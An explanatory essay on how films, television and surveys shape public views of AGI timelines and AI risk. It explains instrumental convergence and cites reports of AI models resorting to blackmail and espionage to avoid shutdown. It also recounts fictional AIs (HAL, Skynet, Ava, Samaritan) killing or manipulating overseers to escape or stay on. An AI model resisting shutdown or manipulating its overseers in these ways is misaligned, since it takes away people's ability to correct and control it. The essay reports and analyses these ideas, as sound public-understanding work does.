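# How film, television and comedy tell the public about AGI timelines and risks

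## What are AGI timelines and AI risk, and what do people already believe about them?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers and AI companies disagree about when it will arrive and whether it could lead to catastrophe. The public hears about both questions from news reports and company announcements, but also from films, television series, comedians and online video. Screenwriters were writing about thinking machines decades before anyone could talk to one. Most Americans now worry about where AI is heading, and for years many of them have expected AGI sooner than experts did, although their answers about dates vary widely with the wording of the question.

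### The terms

A system would count as AGI if, for example, it could keep a firm's accounts, translate its contracts and repair its software, each about as well as a competent professional. Definitions vary a good deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, defines AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Other surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which may mean outperforming the average person at most paid work or outperforming everyone at everything.

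Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have been far better than human players for years. A superintelligence would also have that kind of lead in science, military strategy and persuasion.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, properly stated as probabilities spread over years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) summarizes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the median forecast, 2047, leaves out the 10% chance that it arrives by 2027 and the 50% chance that it arrives after 2047.

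Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a company trains a customer-service system to reduce the number of complaints, and the system learns to make the complaint form harder to find. The number falls, as the company asked, without any malfunction.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Examples include a pandemic that kills everyone and a world where people survive under machines they can never again overrule. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count, because societies could recover from it.

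### The argument for catastrophe, and the replies

The main argument for catastrophic risk is that a capable AI system could do great harm without being malicious. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something different from what they intended. Even a small difference could be dangerous if the system is far more capable than its supervisors, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unaltered and has more money, computers and influence. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A system with the goal of maximising a factory's output would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even without any fear of death, because it can't run the factory once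 it is off. People who try to correct the system, or who stand between it and something it can use, are then obstacles. If it is capable enough to prevail over them, humanity loses control, or dies out, as a side effect. In the *Terminator* films, by contrast, the machines set out to kill people.

Sceptics deny one step or another of the argument. Field drew the most common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers and put them to 111 experts, most of them academics. Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. The first objection has weakened as forecasts have shortened. The main disagreement between the two sides is over the off switch,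 because the worried side expects a sufficiently capable system to foresee the switch and get round it. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the safety researchers in Field's sample, only about ten people, gave the off-switch objection an average of 1.29, while the academics averaged 2.93.

Field reports individual estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Between those extremes, the camps overlap more than their public dispute suggests. In the survey, 43% said catastrophic risks were generally overstated, yet 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must believe both. Field also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the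 name, and that the experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Field infers that communication should begin with the concepts. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about a subject tend to read up on it. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field approached replied.

### What the public fears

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States, and 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a larger share of Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

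Those answers don't show what people are afraid of. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs, schools or data centres without thinking about extinction. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose first concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "People relate to that".

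Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports a headline figure of 73% of American adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults similarly found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to mid-September coverage by Express News (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

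These high numbers come from mildly worded questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Quinnipiac also polled people shortly after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have temporarily raised the figures. When the same pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The misalignment argument is about the second danger, which is the greater worry for only a third of people. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

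In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then both researchers on AI governance, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report, gives 12% as the share who expected such technology to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. This figure isn't directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because Zhang and Dafoe asked people to pick the one outcome they expected in the long run, while Quinnipiac asked about concern over a possibility. Public fear may well have grown since 2018, but the two figures can't show by how much.

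### When the public expects it

Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is asked. Between June and October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey, and 1,026 completed it. The survey's version of AGI was robots or computers "that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Respondents had to choose whether AI development will or will not one day produce them, and 28.4% said it will. About one in eight expected them within ten years.

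The figure is low partly because the question offered only two answers. A respondent who thought AGI had a 40% chance of arriving had to tick "will not", along with those who thought it impossible. The phrase "all types of jobs" also sets a higher standard, and such wording affects experts' answers too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116, 69 years later, for machines that can take over every occupation, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

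In the Swedish data, more people expected superintelligent machines that humans cannot control (33.9%) than expected machines that can do every job (28.4%). This is odd, because a superintelligent machine should be able to do most jobs easily. People may find it harder to imagine a robot cutting hair than a computer outwitting a government. Films may contribute to this, but Fors Connolly and colleagues did not ask about them. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, but the correlation was weak, and three-quarters of the Swedes invited to the survey declined to take part.

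In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then fitted a curve to each person's three answers, and the average of these curves reached 50% in 2026. The average for AI researchers, who had answered a similar question in 2016, reached 50% in 2061. The researchers were given a stricter definition, machines better than all humans at all tasks, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, because an earlier pilot with a different definition had also produced early dates.

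Some of that 54% probably came from people who had no idea and chose the middle of the scale. Still, other American data support the same conclusion. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit, surveyed Americans in 2021 and twice in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a median expectation of two years until AGI and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. The institute gave respondents no definitions, and their expectation that AGI would arrive three years before human-level AI suggests that many of them took "general" to mean something like a versatile chatbot.

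### What the experts expected, then and now

Expert forecasts have not steadily converged over time. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first large surveys, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Most later surveys used stricter definitions. One such survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports answers from late 2019. The figures in the two most recent rows below come from a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

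| Who answered | When | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | 2061 |
| US public (Zhang and Dafoe) | 2018 | 2026 |
| AI researchers (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | late 2019 | 2060 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | 2047 |

The year the public predicted has now arrived, and the prediction was too early by Zhang and Dafoe's definition, which covers nursing and plumbing as well as office work. But researchers' forecasts have since moved much closer to the public's, by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, had gone further by April 2025, with a median of 2031 for the first general AI system.

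The 2026 review describes a pattern in which forecasters place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks them, though the pattern rests on a small set of old predictions. Of the five expert rows above, only the 2023 figure, at 24 years, falls within that range. Müller and Bostrom's experts put the even chance of AGI about 27 years ahead, just outside it, and the other three rows put it 38 to 45 years ahead. The 69-year wording effect is a better reason to treat all these dates with caution, because it appeared within a single survey of people who know the subject.

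### Where people say they learn about AI

The best figures on where the public gets its beliefs about AI date from July 2019, when Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). Asked where they learned about AI, 45% named social media, 42% television reports and commentary, 40% films or television shows, 32% magazine or online articles, and 31% family and friends. Only 13% mentioned their own experience with products that use AI. One American respondent said that in films and science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly", and complained that nobody seemed to watch or read them any more.

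Kelley and colleagues also cite two American surveys. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of people had seen none of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a survey by the investment firm Blumberg, from 2021 or earlier, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but this figure does not separate fiction from news or social media posts.

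All of this predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and direct experience of AI has since become far more common. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults an open question about what type of AI first comes to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. About half of adults still did not use chatbots. These answers are also a poor guide to where people's fears come from, because someone can think of ChatGPT when a pollster mentions AI and of *The Terminator* when discussing what might go wrong.

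## How do films and television series portray dangerous AI?

Films cast AI as a villain about half the time. In several of the best-known ones, the machine's motive is close to the one that worries safety researchers. But the fight differs from the one these researchers describe, because screenwriters usually give the machine a face or a voice and give people a chance of winning.

### Counting the machines

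Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in a newsletter about popular-culture data, covers the most films. It used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film had an AI character and, if so, whether that character was humanity's friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films from this decade, after one rise in the 1980s and another from the 2010s. Roughly half of AI characters have been villains throughout the past seventy years, so roughly 7% of recent films have a hostile AI.

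The article doesn't report how often the model labelled films correctly. The choice between friend and foe is also crude for a film like *Terminator 2* (1991), in which one machine protects a boy from another. And the count ignores audience size, so a film that few people watched has the same weight as *The Matrix*.

Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, studied a much smaller sample by hand. From 134 titles, including a few television series, they listed 108 distinct fictional robots. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of the 74 could interact with people at close to a human level. Saffari and colleagues chose titles mostly for their current popularity and required only a score above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper against exaggerated claims about AGI, nevertheless describe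 the sample as the most highly rated science-fiction films.

The figure of 74 reflects casting much more than danger, since it includes both the fussy C-3PO of *Star Wars* and the assassin of *The Terminator*. Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants, 49 stay loyal to their owners. The sample also leans towards recent American and Western European productions, and six of the 108 robots come from the *Terminator* series.

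*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) analysed nine feature films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each. Rebellious AIs in these films tend to be independent general intelligences, and their stories tend to be very violent. Where an AI does care work or management and the violence stays contained, the plot moves towards coexistence. Nine films are too few to establish how common this pattern is. Part of it is also close to true by definition, because a program that does one narrow task under supervision is in no position to rebel. The vote threshold also selects hits, which may be more violent than other films about AI.

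Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group words that occur together in 565 pages of synopses from 113 films. The largest of the six groups, with 27% of the classified text, includes words such as "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "run", and comes mainly from the *Terminator* films. Another group, mostly from *Star Wars*, is about AI as an ally in battle and has 22%. The smallest, with 8%, includes "computer", "president", "government" and "military", and covers films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which the United States entrusts its defence to a supercomputer. These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. Still, the gap between 27% and 8% suggests that the stories give much more space to fighting the machine than to the institutions that put it in charge.

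Hostile AI in films sometimes threatens only individuals. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a study of Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s. The AI endangered the whole of society in 15 of the films and only individuals in 14. By that count, about half of the threatening AIs in these films pose no existential risk.

### Five dangerous machines

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter and wants the mission to succeed. HAL reports a fault that the two astronauts who are awake can't find, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is wrong. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. Nobody expects violence, because the 9000 series has a perfect record. Within hours of learning of the plan, HAL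 kills one of the astronauts outside the ship, switches off the life support of three hibernating colleagues and refuses to let the last man back in.

Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military network to which the United States hands control of its strategic weapons. According to the second film, it goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet starts a nuclear war to save itself. Its builders do not foresee this. A soldier from the future and Sarah Connor, the woman he has come to protect, know what is coming, but they sound mad to everyone else, and by the second film Connor is in a psychiatric hospital.

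In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the humanoid robot Ava wants to escape the remote house where her maker, Nathan, keeps her. Nathan runs a giant internet company. He trained Ava on its users' data and plans to wipe her memory when he builds the next model. He brings in a young employee, Caleb, to spend a week judging whether she has a mind, but he is really testing whether she can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. She does, and Caleb reprograms the locks a day earlier than Nathan expects. Ava kills Nathan, leaves Caleb locked in the house and heads for the city.

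The talking operating systems in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) kill nobody, but they do harm, because people come to depend on them and are then abandoned. One of them, Samantha, wants company and experience, and a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with her. Over some months she outgrows him. She admits that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same moment and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together for an existence beyond matter, which their customers had no idea might happen. *15 AI movies to add to your summer watchlist*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, classes Samantha as "good", which is a fair description of her intentions.

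The CBS series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) has two AIs. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the Machine so that the US government can find terrorist plots in its surveillance data. He fears it from the start because earlier versions lied to him and one tried to kill him, so he limits what it can tell people and makes it erase its memory every night. Its rival, Samaritan, has no such limits. A private company wins access to the government's surveillance feeds for Samaritan by secretly steering a terrorist group, and Samaritan then begins imposing its own idea of order on humanity. It rigs an election and orders the deaths of people who might disrupt its plans. This takes about two seasons, and most of the public never notices. Finch's team recognizes the danger beforehand and could stop Samaritan from going online by killing a congressman, but they refuse to do it.

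### How the plots compare with the argument

The table compares the five works with the argument for catastrophic risk. Two cells in its first row are marked "disputed" because people who take the risk seriously disagree on those points. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a think-tank report for policymakers, found accounts in which superintelligence takes anywhere from a few hours to several decades to arrive.

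| | What the AI wants | Body | Speed | Number of systems | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk argument | Almost any goal that people might obstruct | Not needed | Disputed | Disputed | Companies and governments build and deploy it |
| *2001* | To complete its mission | A spaceship, with a voice and camera eyes | Hours | One | Planners put it in charge of the ship |
| *The Terminator* | To survive | None, but it sends humanoid killers | 25 days | One | The military takes people out of its decisions |
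| *Ex Machina* | To escape | A humanoid robot | A week | One, plus other models in the house | One man builds it in secret |
| *Her* | Company and experience | A voice | Months | Many | Customers buy it |
| *Person of Interest* | Order, on its own terms | None, but it has human agents | Years | Two rivals | A company and officials switch it on |

HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* comes closest to the argument that an AI would resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goal if switched off. It resists disconnection for the sake of the mission its makers gave it. Skynet in the *Terminator* films also fights to stay on, but the films never explain why, so viewers could easily assume its drive to survive is an instinct like their own.

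Eden reports that nearly all careful writing about superintelligence treats indifference as the danger and dismisses spontaneous malevolence as fantasy. Ava's escape in *Ex Machina* is probably the clearest portrayal of that indifference. She shows no anger towards Caleb, who has helped her, but leaves him behind a locked door once he is no longer useful.

*Her* departs furthest from the argument. Jonze lets the operating systems magically leave matter behind, so they don't need to compete with people for computers, energy or raw materials. If they couldn't do this, thousands of rapidly improving minds would still be running on somebody's hardware, and they might cause much worse problems than Theodore's heartbreak.

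*Person of Interest* is the most informative about human choice. Officials and executives make a series of decisions, some out of corruption and others merely out of fear, and each gives the AI Samaritan a little more access. In *Ex Machina*, by contrast, a lone genius, Nathan, builds the machine in a private house. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Hermann (2021) finds this an implausible picture of how science works. The lone-genius premise also makes the remedy look simple, because one sensible person in Nathan's place could have stopped the project, while a company with rivals has less freedom to stop.

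No character in the five works forecasts when AGI will arrive, for example by giving it a 10% chance within four years. Characters either have no idea what is coming or, like the soldier in *The Terminator*, know because they have already lived through it. Stat Significant similarly concludes that films tend to place self-aware AI either just ahead or in the far future, and seldom in between. HAL is an exception, since it says it became operational in January 1992, 24 years after the release of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

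### What drama needs

Hermann argues that the need for drama determines what kind of AI a story features. A writer who wants a story about love, slavery or rebellion needs an AI that can take part in it, and so creates either a humanoid robot or an all-powerful system. Actors play or voice these machines because the audience has to care about them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, made much the same point when he told Empire that films about AI are "made by humans, for humans".

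An opponent without a face is hard to dramatise. Stat Significant's article began as a complaint that the Entity, the formless program in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, was dull because it had a master plan and nothing else. *Person of Interest* dealt with this by giving the AI Samaritan human employees whom the heroes could chase and shoot. On screen, a visible enemy replaces the ordinary form of modern AI, which is software running on rented computers. A viewer who has learned to look for a robot may not think of a program that moves money or writes persuasive emails.

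A feature film also needs a climax within about two hours. *The Skynet Fallacy*, an essay on film and technology, objects that cinema focuses on "singular minds and decisive moments" while real systems sort job applications and reject mortgage applicants. The director Chris Weitz moved from something like the second kind of subject to the first while making the horror film *AfrAId* (2024). According to the NZ Herald, he began with surveillance capitalism, the idea that technology companies exploit people's data and undermine their humanity, but turned to a malicious AI after ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E appeared. The change makes sense for a feature film, because data collection harms people a little at a time, with no obvious moment at which to end the story.

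The third requirement, that victory be possible, removes the most from the argument for catastrophe. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject, points out that Skynet never does anything especially clever. People and machines fight with guns on fairly even terms, and there would be no film if people stood no chance. A real superintelligence would probably win early, perhaps without a visible battle.

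This constraint is looser now that dystopian endings often replace the classical Hollywood happy ending, as Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* notes. Its example is *Alien: Covenant* (2017), in which an android defeats the last human in its way. The machine also wins in *Ex Machina*. But both films end with a few people dead or trapped, and neither shows what happens to the rest of humanity.

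Critics disagree about which real danger these conventions hide. Hermann thinks it is the use of AI by governments and companies to score, monitor and manipulate people, and that conscious machines distract from this. Safety researchers mostly object that the films misrepresent loss of control. A film with an indifferent superintelligence and no chance of victory would satisfy them, but Hermann would still consider it a distraction. Hermann prefers to read fictional AI as metaphor, so that HAL can stand for organisations that blame "human error" because they can't admit their own flaws. That is a good reading of the film, but it doesn't settle whether a real system could come to resist its operators.

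### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

The Terminator is probably the most famous AI in fiction. In a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society, 76% of respondents recognised the name, more than for any other science-fiction AI (Hermann, 2020, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*). Many people who warn about AI wish the Terminator were not associated with the subject.

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She complains that the image leads people to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", while real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent. Others have objected similarly. skluug quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who in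 2021 called it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". skluug also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about misaligned AI, who said in 2018 that everyone in the debate was annoyed by the pictures.

skluug's reply is to go back to the script. In the first film the soldier explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second Skynet strikes when its operators try to turn it off. Neither speech mentions hatred. Skynet removes people because they could stop it, which is instrumental convergence in outline. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine delivers a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

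Judging by the text of the films, skluug is right and Eden is wrong to describe Skynet as malevolent. But Skynet's motive takes up only a few lines of dialogue, while the killer with the gun is on screen for most of the running time. The word groups that Peiro and colleagues found in the synopses, which are about things like doors, trucks and pistols, fairly summarize what happens in a *Terminator* film. Communicators who disown the comparison may be right about what people remember of the plot, even if they are wrong about the plot itself. Neither Javorsky nor skluug offers evidence about what people remember.

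skluug concedes several differences. Time travel is absurd, though people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are presumably not asking about that. Skynet's lack of cleverness is a more serious flaw, and it would make the real danger "worse than Terminator". The films also depict only one route to disaster, in which a single system quickly becomes able to threaten humanity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described another, in which society comes to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, including over armed forces, and then loses control when they fail together. When the journalist Dylan Matthews used Christiano's scenarios to argue that an AI disaster would not resemble *The Terminator*, he took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, with the military as a central example, and that this part of his account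 "really is more like Terminator".

skluug thinks that people who reject the comparison between AI risk and *The Terminator* mostly fear ridicule, and that rejecting it is dishonest and unlikely to work. The part of the plot that many people find silly is that machines exterminate humanity, so a speaker who disowns the film and then describes the same outcome gains nothing. That seems right when a listener asks directly whether the danger is real. The argument is weaker for bringing up the film unprompted, because the comparison also reminds people of the cyborgs and the one-liners.

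Interviewed by Stone (2025) for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang says of the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, "I don't find the argument plausible in the slightest". He thinks that people who imagine an AI turning on humanity in pursuit of its goals are projecting the values of start-up founders onto it, particularly growth at all costs and a scorched-earth approach to competition.

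Chiang may well be right about why the idea appeals to Silicon Valley, but this doesn't refute the argument, because instrumental convergence can occur without ambition or a love of growth. HAL has neither, only a job and a crew that is about to disconnect it. A better objection is that real systems won't pursue any goal persistently enough for this to matter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disputes that in the same article. He points to experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and murder to avoid being shut down, but accepts that these experiments don't prove AI will one day try to destroy humanity.

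Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, tells Stone that the films may be part of the cause. AI models learn from text that includes many stories about rogue AI, and in the right situation they may imitate them. "In terms of the outcome on us, what's the difference?" Mitchell asks. The difference might matter to developers trying to fix the behavior, because removing those stories from the training data would help only to the extent that the models are imitating HAL, and not if they resist shutdown because being shut down would stop them from finishing a task.

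## Does watching fiction about AI change what people believe?

People who watch a lot of science fiction hold much the same views on AI as people who watch little. When researchers do find a difference, it is usually small, and regular viewers are warier of some uses of AI but more favourable towards others. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that films changed anyone's mind. The clearest before-and-after evidence on a single film comes from a disaster film about climate change, which made German cinemagoers more willing to act but less convinced that the danger was likely.

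### Two theories of how stories change beliefs

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a type of media gradually shifts people's beliefs towards the world it shows. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s to explain the influence of television. Television drama contains far more violent crime than ordinary life, so heavy viewers should overestimate their chance of becoming a victim. Researchers call a shift in a factual estimate like this a first-order effect. A second-order effect is a shift in attitude, such as deciding that strangers can't be trusted. Someone can overestimate crime and still trust strangers, so the two effects don't have to occur together.

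Gerbner studied television as a whole, but many later researchers look at one genre at a time. The obvious first-order prediction is that regular viewers of AI fiction will think AI is more likely to turn on people. The second-order prediction is that they will distrust AI more and be more supportive of restricting it.

Cultivation, however, depends on stories repeating the same message, and AI fiction is divided about danger. Only about half of its AI characters are villains. Films are much more consistent in showing AI as a conscious individual that talks and often has a body. The theory therefore most firmly predicts that regular viewers will expect AI to resemble a person. It predicts little about AGI timelines, because films set self-aware machines in either the near or the far future.

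*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies cultivation theory to AGI and considers how news and entertainment may shape people's outlooks through both thoughts and feelings. It makes sense to separate the two, because a film could frighten someone without changing when they expect AGI.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which tends to reduce counter-arguing. A viewer worried about whether Caleb will get out of the house in *Ex Machina* isn't checking whether Ava's abilities are plausible, and may leave the cinema with an assumption they would have challenged in a lecture. Transportation can happen in one evening, whereas cultivation takes years of viewing. Its effect depends on how absorbed the viewer is, and its direction depends on the story. Absorbed viewers tend to like the protagonist more, so *Her*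 might make someone fonder of AI companions even though the companions leave at the end.

Science fiction may change people's beliefs less than other genres do. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe experiments in which people read stories and then answered questions about the real world. Readers used information from stories with fantastic settings, but less than from stories with everyday ones. Perhaps a spaceship or a time traveller reminds people to keep the story separate from what they know.

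### What surveys of viewers have found

Four American studies compare people's exposure to science fiction or entertainment with their opinions of AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample in March 2020 and 62% of them again that autumn. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) used a survey from spring 2020, along with some focus groups. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young studied autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and summarised their results for the politics site Good Authority. The most recent study, *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025), is about farming and surveyed Californians in February and March 2025.

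| Study | People surveyed | Measure of exposure | What went with more exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 US adults, then 1,205 of them again | How often they watch science fiction | No overall difference in support for AI |
| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 US residents | Whether they get information about AI from entertainment | No difference in believing AI could take over the world |
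| Carpenter and Young | 1,000 US residents | Which science-fiction films and series they have seen | More opposition to autonomous weapons |
| Bingaman and Tellesen | 601 Californians | How often they watch science fiction | Expecting more harm to farming, but no difference on ten other questions |

None of the four studies reports when people expected AGI to arrive, so they offer evidence about attitudes and the fear of a takeover but not about timelines.

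Brewer and colleagues have the strongest design, because they followed the same people over time. They asked whether respondents supported the development of AI, public funding for AI research and a ban on AI, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). After they allowed for politics, religion, education and other differences, science-fiction viewing had no significant relationship with support in March, or with how support changed by the autumn. People who watched science fiction nearly every day were an estimated 0.12 points more supportive in March than people who seldom watched it, which is a trivial difference.

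They also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About one in ten mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Regular viewers were more likely to mention a fictional AI, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger running out of control. People who mentioned fiction were also no less supportive of AI than people who didn't. This suggests that films often give people their example of AI but not their opinion of it.

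The link between watching science fiction and support varied with people's other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science-fiction viewers ended the study at 2.89 on the support scale and non-viewers at 2.30. Among people who never followed such news, the two groups were almost level, at 2.40 and 2.33. But keen viewers who regularly talked about new technology with friends, family or colleagues ended lower than keen viewers who never did, at 1.77 compared with 2.65.

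Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a threat, led viewers to treat fiction's menacing machines as exaggerations. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because killer robots are more fun to talk about than helpful ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't ask what people had talked about. The three combinations of viewing, news and conversation also matter very little. The basic model accounted for 48.5% of the variation in people's autumn attitudes, largely because their attitudes in March predicted them so well, and adding the combinations raised this to 49.3%. Later papers have cited the study as evidence that science-fiction viewers support AI, which is true only of those who also follow technology news.

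Nader and colleagues found no link between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world. People who used entertainment as a source were more likely than others to think AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but the difference was slightly larger for people who used the news. Most respondents had several sources, so it is hard to attribute their beliefs to any one of them.

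People's views were more closely related to whether they found the portrayals realistic. Leaving aside people with no view either way, 83% of those who found them realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who didn't. The first group were also far more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI. They were slightly more likely to say AI could take over the world, by 24% to 19%. Nader and colleagues treat this last difference as significant, but with groups of 455 and 175 people, a gap that large would turn up by chance almost one time in five. People may have been thinking of different portrayals when they answered, since 57% called the AI in *Black Mirror* realistic and 54% the AI in *Her*, but only 35% the AI in the *Terminator* films.

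The focus groups, made up of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, watched clips from *Terminator 2* and discussed whether worrying about such an apocalypse was justified. Only one participant found doomsday realistic, and thought it would look nothing like the film. That participant expected a system that is brilliant in one respect and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while optimising some product, which is close to the misalignment argument.

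Carpenter and Young found the clearest sign of wariness. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than people who had seen little. But the relationship held only for the most devoted fans, and when respondents explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter and Young conclude in Good Authority that most Americans who dislike these weapons have legitimate fears about the weapons themselves.

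In California, people who watched more science fiction expected AI to do more harm to agriculture. The most and least frequent viewers differed by about a third of a point on a four-point scale. But viewing was not related to expectations about AI's effect on society as a whole, support for four specific uses on farms, or trust in five kinds of developer. Bingaman and Tellesen suggest that viewers associate AI with post-apocalyptic films, where food is scarce. That explanation would be more convincing if the same viewers had also been more pessimistic about society, since those films usually show society collapsing. The study also tested eleven outcomes, so there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would pass its strict test by luck alone.

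### Why the results point in different directions

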